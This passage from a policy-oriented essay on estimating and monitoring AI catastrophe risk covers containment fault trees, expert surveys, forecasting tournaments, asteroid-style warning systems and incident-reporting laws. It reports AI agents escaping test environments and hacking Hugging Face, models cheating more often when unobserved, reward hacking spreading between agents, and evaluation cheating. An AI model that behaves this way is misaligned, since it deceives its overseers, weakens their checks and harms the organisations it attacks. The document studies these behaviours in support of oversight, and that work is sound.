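| Limits on a slow takeoff fail | Invented | 30% |
| At least one of these limits fails, so the AI takes off | 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 | 44% |
| Developers use no containment for the superintelligence | Invented | 10% |
| It escapes the containment they do use | Invented | 30% |
| Nothing contains the superintelligence | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 | 37% |
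| The AI takes off and nothing contains it | 0.44 × 0.37 | 16% |

The last row depends on whether two conditions are joined by "and" or "or". Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail *or* the superintelligence escapes containment, then restate this as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result. The second version makes more sense, since an AI system that never becomes superintelligent can't escape as a superintelligence. With "or", the same invented numbers give 65% instead of 16%. If each of the other five conditions had a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.5% with "and" but 2% with "or".

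Elsewhere in the diagram, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave a gate undecided. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same as the system improves, or openness to correction. Researchers did not know whether one measure would be enough or all four would be necessary, so the gate is labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the chance that this stage fails is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing would hardly help someone who didn't know which gate was right.

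Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when failures share a cause. A company in a hurry might skimp on both containment and safe goals. If one company in ten does this and the rest do everything properly, both safeguards fail together 10% of the time, but multiplying their separate 10% failure rates gives only 1%. Barrett and Baum describe a link in the opposite direction, in which building a seed AI early, on slower computers, may make its takeoff easier to contain but gives developers less time to work out safe goals.

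Even a completed tree would leave out criminals who use AI and the slow accumulation of smaller harms. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence gaining the power to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe.

The tree is more useful as a list of questions to investigate. There is now a little evidence on some of its branches. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments. The agents were far from superintelligent and some of the tests were poorly secured, but these were real cases of containment failing. There is no such evidence on whether a superintelligence would develop safe goals by itself.

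### What 272 specialists estimated

Asking experts for a probability avoids having to fill in every branch. The survey by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the University of Queensland and MIT, used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them.

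For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios for the following five years. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was lower for every risk but never below 5%.

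| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues described these mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a strict law. The second column therefore can't show how well any particular policy would work.

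Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them, about 20%, completed the survey. The other respondents came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. About 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only nine respondents said they worked for a frontier AI company.

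Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. This is sensible, but people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. It also meant that few people rated some of the risks. While 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, only 34 rated environmental harm.

The figures are averages, so a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 91%, the average is 10%, although the typical expert thinks the danger is small. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. A reader would need the median as well as the average to tell whether most of the panel was worried or a few members were very worried.

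Experts needed to expect only one of ten types of harm to rate an outcome "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars after a pilot test, because some of the risks were already causing more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The level below "catastrophic" still ended at 10 billion dollars, so a loss of 50 billion fitted neither level.

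The example for infrastructure was "multiple countries without power". Read literally, that includes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, even though most people had electricity again within a day. An expert thinking of such a blackout could reasonably give a probability well above 10% and still agree with a colleague that AI was very unlikely to kill a million people.

According to MIT's summary, most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That would clearly be right for a million deaths, but less obviously so for a financial loss on the scale of a bad hurricane, especially if the loss were spread across the world economy.

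The 18 risks of at least 10% each overlap heavily, so combining them as if they were independent would be misleading. A single disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

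The University of Queensland press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) handles this fairly well by reporting "at least" a 10% probability of a catastrophe. If the panel's averages are taken at face value, the combined probability must be at least as high as the largest single figure, 21.5%. How much higher it is depends on the overlap, which nobody measured.

The study is decent evidence that many people who work on AI risk expect serious harm soon and think moderate precautions would reduce it. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because its closest categories also include accidents and criminal misuse, and it covers only the period to 2030.

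### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Specialists know their subject but may have little practice at estimating probabilities. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events like elections and wars over months or a few years. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both groups the same questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone and then debated in online teams with people from their own group. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. For some other questions, they rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers.

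The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. The two groups' estimates barely converged despite the debate.

Both figures are far smaller than those from the 2026 survey, even though the survey covered a much shorter period. The threshold probably explains most of the difference. Extinction means the death of everyone, whereas the survey also counted a loss of 100 billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues make a closer comparison with forecasting tournaments that set the bar at about 800 million deaths and gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The survey also reported averages, while the tournament's headline figures are medians.

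By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and in a mathematics competition for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
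|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI results are not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have got all of them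 wrong.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where progress exceeded the forecast by 20 percentage points.

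Any improvement was short-lived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they had expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own March 2025 article on AGI, which many readers had dismissed as hype, was too cautious about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026.

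### From errors about progress to errors about catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters must also have underestimated the risk of extinction. That may be true, but it doesn't follow directly. A forecast of catastrophe combines a view about how capable AI will become with a view about what happens then. Two people could arrive at 0.38% in very different ways:

| | Chance of superintelligence by 2100 | Chance that it causes extinction | Result |
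|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| Second forecaster | 95% | 0.4% | 0.38% |

If both forecasters learn that superintelligence is certain to arrive, the first should raise the estimate tenfold, to 3.8%, but the second should raise it only to 0.4%. The benchmark results therefore give the first forecaster a strong reason to revise the estimate but are almost irrelevant to the second, who already expected AI to become very capable. At least some of the tournament's superforecasters probably resembled the first, since superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave it 9%.

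Faster progress can also change the second column in either direction, because it leaves less time to make AI safe but may produce better defences. A high test score doesn't always mean an ability to do harm. After the randomised trial of whether language models improved people's laboratory skills, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak.

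The tournament's own data are not much help here. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. That could change in 2030, when the next large group of questions will have answers.

The extinction forecasts can never be scored satisfactorily. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, will score slightly better than the experts, who gave it 97%. If humanity is extinct, the experts will have been closer, but nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A less extreme catastrophe would be easier to learn from, which is one reason to ask forecasters about smaller AI disasters as well.

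### Whether to give a number at all

Given these problems, an official might reasonably refuse to publish a probability. Willis and colleagues largely refused in RAND's assessment, and they give two reasons.

The first is that there is too little evidence. AI is entirely new as a source of catastrophe, and they doubt that even a carefully structured survey of experts can make up for that. They would have little confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

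Willis and colleagues' second reason is that probabilities let people rank dangers against each other, even very different ones. An asteroid strike is a natural process with a long record, while an AI catastrophe would depend on what people decide to build and how they use it. They think that ranking such different things by a single number "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

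Some people prefer to describe how each catastrophe could unfold, in what some researchers call a storyline. Planners can use it to see which parts scientists understand and which they don't, look for points where someone could step in, and test their existing plans against it. For example, a storyline in which a faulty warning system leads to nuclear war suggests that a person should check every alarm, however likely the war is.

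This is a good way to design precautions, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend on them. Suppose a 1 billion dollar programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars. The programme pays for itself if the original chance is above 0.1%, because 0.1% × 10% × 10 trillion dollars is 1 billion dollars. A minister who accepts the other figures but rejects the programme as a waste of money is implicitly assuming that the chance is lower than that.

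The minister might instead doubt that the programme would work. This is a good objection, but it is also a judgement about probability, and colleagues can challenge it only if the minister states it. Unstated probabilities are no more reliable than published ones, because they rest on the same thin evidence, and nobody can check them later in the way that the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts.

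Willis and colleagues are right that a single figure for AI would look far more precise than it is. But they give a range for the likelihood of nuclear war this century, from negligible to above 80%, and could have done the same for AI. Their summary table lists the likelihood of an AI catastrophe only as "deeply uncertain", which a worried reader can take to mean "quite possible" and a sceptical one "not worth planning for". A wide range would be more informative, as long as it came with the threshold for catastrophe, the period and the method behind each end.

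Choosing a policy when the range is that wide is a separate problem, but it doesn't always require a precise estimate. In the example above, the minister only needs to know whether the chance is above 0.1%, not whether it is 1% or 10%.

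## Warning signs for an event that has not happened

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe go out of date as the technology changes, so officials also need warning signs to watch. The best-developed system for monitoring a rare disaster is the one for asteroids. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers track the objects that might, publish the chance of an impact and revise it as new observations come in. Whether a similar system could work for AI depends on why this one works for asteroids.

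### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope station in Chile reported a new asteroid that was big enough to destroy a city. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 2024 YR4 quickly rose to the top of the risk lists that NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) publish, because it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. BBC Sky at Night Magazine gives the chance of impact as it changed over the following weeks:

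| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's own estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day, according to *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

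ESA explained at the time that the rise was an expected result of learning more about the orbit. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a stretch of space that is 100 Earth-widths long and includes the Earth. If every crossing point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations then shorten the stretch to 33 Earth-widths. The Earth is still inside it, so the chance rises to 3%. The next observations shorten the stretch again, this time leaving the Earth outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. About 97 of every 100 asteroids rated at 3% should miss, so a miss does not mean the warning was a mistake.

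Astronomers translate these figures for the public with the Torino Scale, which runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (global catastrophe) and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 was rated level 3, which means an object has more than a 1% chance of causing "localized destruction". Live Science's *Just the tip of the iceberg* adds that scientists expect further observations of a level 3 object to bring the chance down to zero. The rating stayed the same while the odds climbed above 3% and fell back to 1.5%, so the official message changed less than the headlines did.

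The asteroid Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale in December 2004. According to ESA, astronomers soon found it in data from earlier that year, which ruled out an impact in 2029. A similar search for 2024 YR4 found nothing, so astronomers had to wait for new observations. For about a week in February, the full moon made the sky too bright for most observations. An astronomer quoted in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* expects low Torino ratings to become common and "not particularly newsworthy". People will probably get used to them, just as they are used to forecasts of a small chance of rain.

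### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Asteroid monitoring works partly because the physics is known. NASA and ESA each used their own software, and their estimates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. No equation converts AI test results into a probability of losing control, so two competent teams could look at the same results and disagree by a factor of ten.

Astronomers can also keep observing the same object, and by 18 February they had 370 observations of 2024 YR4 over 55 days. AI evaluators can test a model hundreds of times without waiting for good viewing conditions. But companies replace their models every few months, and they often use the newest ones internally before anyone outside can test them.

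Finally, unlike an asteroid, an AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Developers can also react to a safety test by training a model on its questions, which improves the model's score whether or not the model has become safer.

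Physics is the most serious gap. Without a theory, nobody can combine everything known about AI into a single daily probability. A monitoring framework has to follow several separate signals instead, and four seem most useful:

- Capability: what an AI system can do when people tell it to try
- Behaviour: what it does when nobody has asked it to break the rules
- Exposure: how far hospitals, power grids and other critical services rely on AI
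- Incidents: what has already gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong

### Capability: the UK's hardest hacking test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of AI models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

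GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

These results are good evidence of what the models can do under favourable conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A criminal with an ordinary account would find the same attack much harder.

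Zero Energy has also lost some of its value as a warning sign. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so a better model could not score higher. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

A capability score depends on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A low score may therefore mean that the tester stopped too early. A high score can also be wrong, because a model that finds the answer key may look more skilled than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the capability evaluations it examined.

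Even a perfect capability test would not show whether a model would attack anyone without instructions, so a high score alone is not enough reason to raise an alarm.

### Behaviour: how often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task to get a good result without doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

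Gray Swan lists this test under "loss of control", but cheating on a task is far less serious than taking over a data centre. Some evidence connects the two. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were also cheating, since they did it to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. But nobody has shown that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is ten times as likely to escape control as one with a rate of 0.8%.

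An average can also hide a dangerous case. If a model never cheated in 24 of the 25 scenarios but cheated in 20% of runs in the other, its average rate would be 0.8%. The 20% rate would matter a great deal if that scenario resembled work on a power grid. The number of tasks matters too, since an agent that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks does so 8,000 times.

The tracker tests how agents behave "while working for users", but companies increasingly run them in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the proportion reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour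 cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for one agent may therefore not predict how hundreds behave when they work together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

Cheating can also go unnoticed. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search records of earlier tests for cheating and had people check each case it found. NIST warns that the software may have missed some cases, so its figures may understate how often the models cheated.

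The capability and behaviour signals currently conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra is the least likely of Gray Swan's 20 models to cheat, and it is also one of the two that beat Zero Energy. Officials need to see both results, because a monitoring framework that averaged them would misleadingly rate the model as middling. A very capable model that hardly ever misbehaves could be safer than a weaker one that often does, or it could do far more damage when it goes wrong.

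### Exposure: the signal that hardly anyone measures

If an AI system fails or becomes hostile, the damage depends on what relies on it. There is no good public figure for this reliance. AISI's closest work is a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, which covers the tasks that agents now perform. It may show that agents are moving into finance or healthcare, but an official could not use a list of tools to judge whether a particular hospital could cope without agents.

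Asking the services themselves would give a better measure. A health ministry could record how many hospitals have sorted emergency patients for a full day with their AI systems switched off. An energy regulator could count the grid operators that still have staff able to run the controls by hand. A government could also record how many critical services depend on the same model, because one fault in that model could affect them all at once.

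Exposure deserves more attention than it gets. Governments can measure it without access to a company's secret models, and no model can distort the measurement by behaving well in a test. The measurement is useful whatever causes a failure, but it does not help predict when a disaster will happen. Exposure can rise for twenty years without one, as the number of houses on a flood plain often does.

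### Incidents: counting what has already gone wrong

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that collects cases from the news. It classes an event as an "incident" if an AI system led to harm, such as injury, property damage, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure, and as a "hazard" if the event could plausibly have led to an incident but did not. The UN uses "hazard" to mean the dangerous thing itself, whereas the OECD's meaning is closer to what aviation investigators call a near miss.

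The distinction is valuable because near misses are usually more common than accidents, and people can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. But a count based on news reports depends on what journalists find interesting. It will also rise simply because more people use AI. If use grows fivefold in a year and incidents triple, the rate per use falls by 40%.

Other databases collect reports from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 of them, mostly about agents that did more than their users wanted or deleted things. Software rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. The collection is useful for discovering how agents fail, but it can't show how often they do, because nobody has verified the reports and people are presumably more likely to post about a deleted database than about work that went well.

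Incident counts have a deeper problem when the first full event might be the catastrophe. Suppose loss of control could happen in two ways, each with a 1% chance per year. In the first, systems fail in small ways before they fail in a large one, with an average of 100 near misses for every catastrophe. Officials should then expect about one near miss a year. Five years without any would happen less than 1% of the time, so it would be strong evidence that the danger was lower than they thought.

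In the second world, an AI system does nothing suspicious until it can succeed, so there are no near misses. Five clean years would then happen 95% of the time, and the record would provide almost no information. An official who sees only the count cannot tell which world it comes from. Worse, developers who fix every small failure may make the record look clean in both.

The events of 2026 suggest that the first picture is at least partly right, because agents have been clumsy and people have caught them. That is reassuring about present systems, but a more capable system might be less clumsy, so the number of incidents could fall while the danger grows. A monitoring framework should therefore treat a falling count as good news only if the other signals support it.

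### California's duty to report

Journalists and users see only some failures, so a few governments now require companies to report them. California was the first American state to do so for the most powerful AI models. California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

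- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

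The law's threshold for catastrophe is low by the standards of global risk. The California State Assembly summarises it as more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage, so a single plane crash could meet it. But LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. Only the deception category could give the state an early warning.

The Hugging Face attack tested the law in its first year. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI thinks it is far from clear whether the law required a report. In practice, the reporting system missed the most important warning so far, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

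LawAI notes that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so all three laws share the gap. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says California should have adopted an earlier and broader bill (Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026)). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A lawsuit may uncover a lot of evidence, but far too slowly to serve as a warning.

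There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. If companies had to report every odd thing an agent did, the emergency office might receive thousands of reports and overlook the serious ones. A rule could avoid this by listing a few kinds of near miss that must always be reported. For example, "An AI agent entered another organisation's computers without permission" would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not a chatbot that invents a reference.

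SB 53 gives the state some information before anyone gets hurt. Large developers must send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The summaries are confidential. According to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so an employee or a victim doesn't have to wait for the company to do so.

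The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report to the legislature as due on 1 January 2027, and nothing has been filed yet. The report will combine and anonymise the incidents. A report with no incidents would not rule out an event like the Hugging Face attack, which would not have been included either.

### What companies notice and publish

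A duty to report depends on the company's own monitoring. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. No law could have made OpenAI report the attack as its own during those days. Victims are therefore an important second source, and a good scheme would have them report to the same office as AI companies, so that someone could match a strange attack on one company with a strange test at another.

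Companies can also fail to publish what they have promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its latest models, despite having committed to do so. This is a critic's accusation, not a finding by the state, but it concerns the information that officials would most want.

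In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. They argue that this produces evidence for better rules later. They also say California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Given what happened in July, that seems their most urgent recommendation.

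### The EU's serious-incident rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two sets of reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or decide who gets a job. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

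The other set covers the most powerful general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code specifically mentions a model copying its own weights out of the company, which is about as close as any current rule comes to describing an AI escape.

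The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It is broader than California's because one person's serious illness can qualify, as can serious property damage that hurts nobody. But it still mostly covers harm that has already happened. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would seem to fall under the code's cybersecurity deadline, although a company might dispute this if the model was still in internal testing and not yet on the European market. The Act also sets no date for publishing how many incidents companies have reported, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the system works.

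### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose a government tests 1,000 new models, of which 1% are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, which would be a very good record for a test of this kind. The results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All models | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

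Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged models are dangerous, or about 15%. The test is accurate, but safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. This percentage also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 0.1% of models are dangerous, a flagged model has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, and if 10% are, the chance is 67%.

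A second test can help. If its errors are as rare as the first test's and independent of them, a model that fails both has about a 77% chance of being dangerous. But on average, only about 8 of the 10 dangerous models would fail both tests. Independence is also doubtful, because a safe model that fails the first test by misunderstanding a certain kind of instruction may well fail the second for the same reason.

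A 15% chance is still five times the peak figure for 2024 YR4, which astronomers were right to take seriously. They responded mainly by observing the asteroid for a few more weeks, which took few resources. The equivalent for an AI model would be a closer examination before release. Permanently switching off every flagged model would be much harder to defend, because about five out of six would be harmless.

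Nobody knows any of the three numbers. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. To measure a detection rate for dangerous AI, evaluators would need a group of models known to be both capable of causing a catastrophe and disposed to cause one, and no such group exists. They can instead deliberately train a model to hide something and check whether a test finds it. This is worth doing, but a test that detects deliberately trained deception may miss deception that developers did not intend.

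Researchers can already partly test warning signs against smaller events. For example, they could take the cheating rates that Gray Swan published in December 2026 and check in a year whether the models with high rates have caused more incidents per million tasks. If not, officials would have a good reason to stop treating cheating as a warning sign. A positive result would support using cheating rates to predict such incidents, but it would not show that they predict a global catastrophe.

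### Observed and forecast triggers

A signal becomes a warning only when someone has decided in advance what level counts. That threshold can apply to something observed or something forecast. An earthquake alarm has an observed trigger, because it goes off when instruments detect shaking. The rating of the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a forecast trigger, because any impact was almost eight years away.

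AI companies now use both kinds of trigger. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability at its launch in November, and AISI judged that its own results on Zero Energy supported the rating. This is an observed trigger, since it rests on what the model did. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing a speed-up or expecting one. On 10 November 2026, shortly after METR's assessment of how fast its models were improving, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

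Observed triggers are easier to check than forecasts. AISI could run the same kind of test as OpenAI and reach its own conclusion, but an outsider who doubts Anthropic's forecast has little to examine. A company can also adjust a forecast to suit itself. Anthropic made its statement in a document for investors, who may regard rapid progress as good news, so the statement may help the company as well as count against it.

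An observed trigger may come too late to leave time for a response. If a system improves its successors quickly, there might be very little time between the first clear observation and the event itself. Forecast triggers give more time to respond but produce more false alarms.

They also depend heavily on the estimated rate of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February, three months later, it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Suppose a government wants new defences in place before AI can handle tasks ten times as long as today's, and building them takes 18 months. At the slower rate, it has about 27 months and can wait nine months before starting. At the faster rate, it has about 16 months and should have started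 two months ago.

A forecast trigger should therefore react to changes in the trend as well as to the predicted level. It would also help if companies published the speed-up they expect and its expected date, as ESA did with its impact probabilities for 22 December 2032. Outsiders could then check after a year whether the alarm had been false.

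## When to list an unprecedented risk, and what to do about it

Warning signs are useful only if someone is responsible for watching them, and officials rarely get that responsibility until the danger is on a list. The editor of a risk register therefore needs a rule for when to include a danger that has never occurred. The rule should be loose enough to include new kinds of disaster but strict enough that planners don't prepare for far-fetched ones, such as an alien invasion.

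### Four admission rules

There are four simple rules an editor could use:

- Past events: admit a risk only if something like it has happened before.
- Causal pathway: admit it if someone can describe, step by step, how it would happen.
- Minimum probability: admit it if experts put its chance above a threshold.
- Severity: admit it if the worst outcome would be bad enough, however unlikely.

The table applies each rule to superintelligence, a supervolcano, mature nanotechnology and a visit by hostile aliens. "Mature nanotechnology" means machines that build things atom by atom, possibly including weapons and copies of themselves. It doesn't include the nanomaterials already on sale.

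| Rule | Superintelligence | Supervolcano | Mature nanotechnology | Hostile aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | Excluded | Admitted, if ash layers count | Excluded | Excluded |
| Causal pathway | Admitted | Admitted | Unclear | Depends on how strict the rule is |
| At least 1% in 30 years | Depends on the experts | Excluded | No good estimate | No good estimate |
| Severity | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

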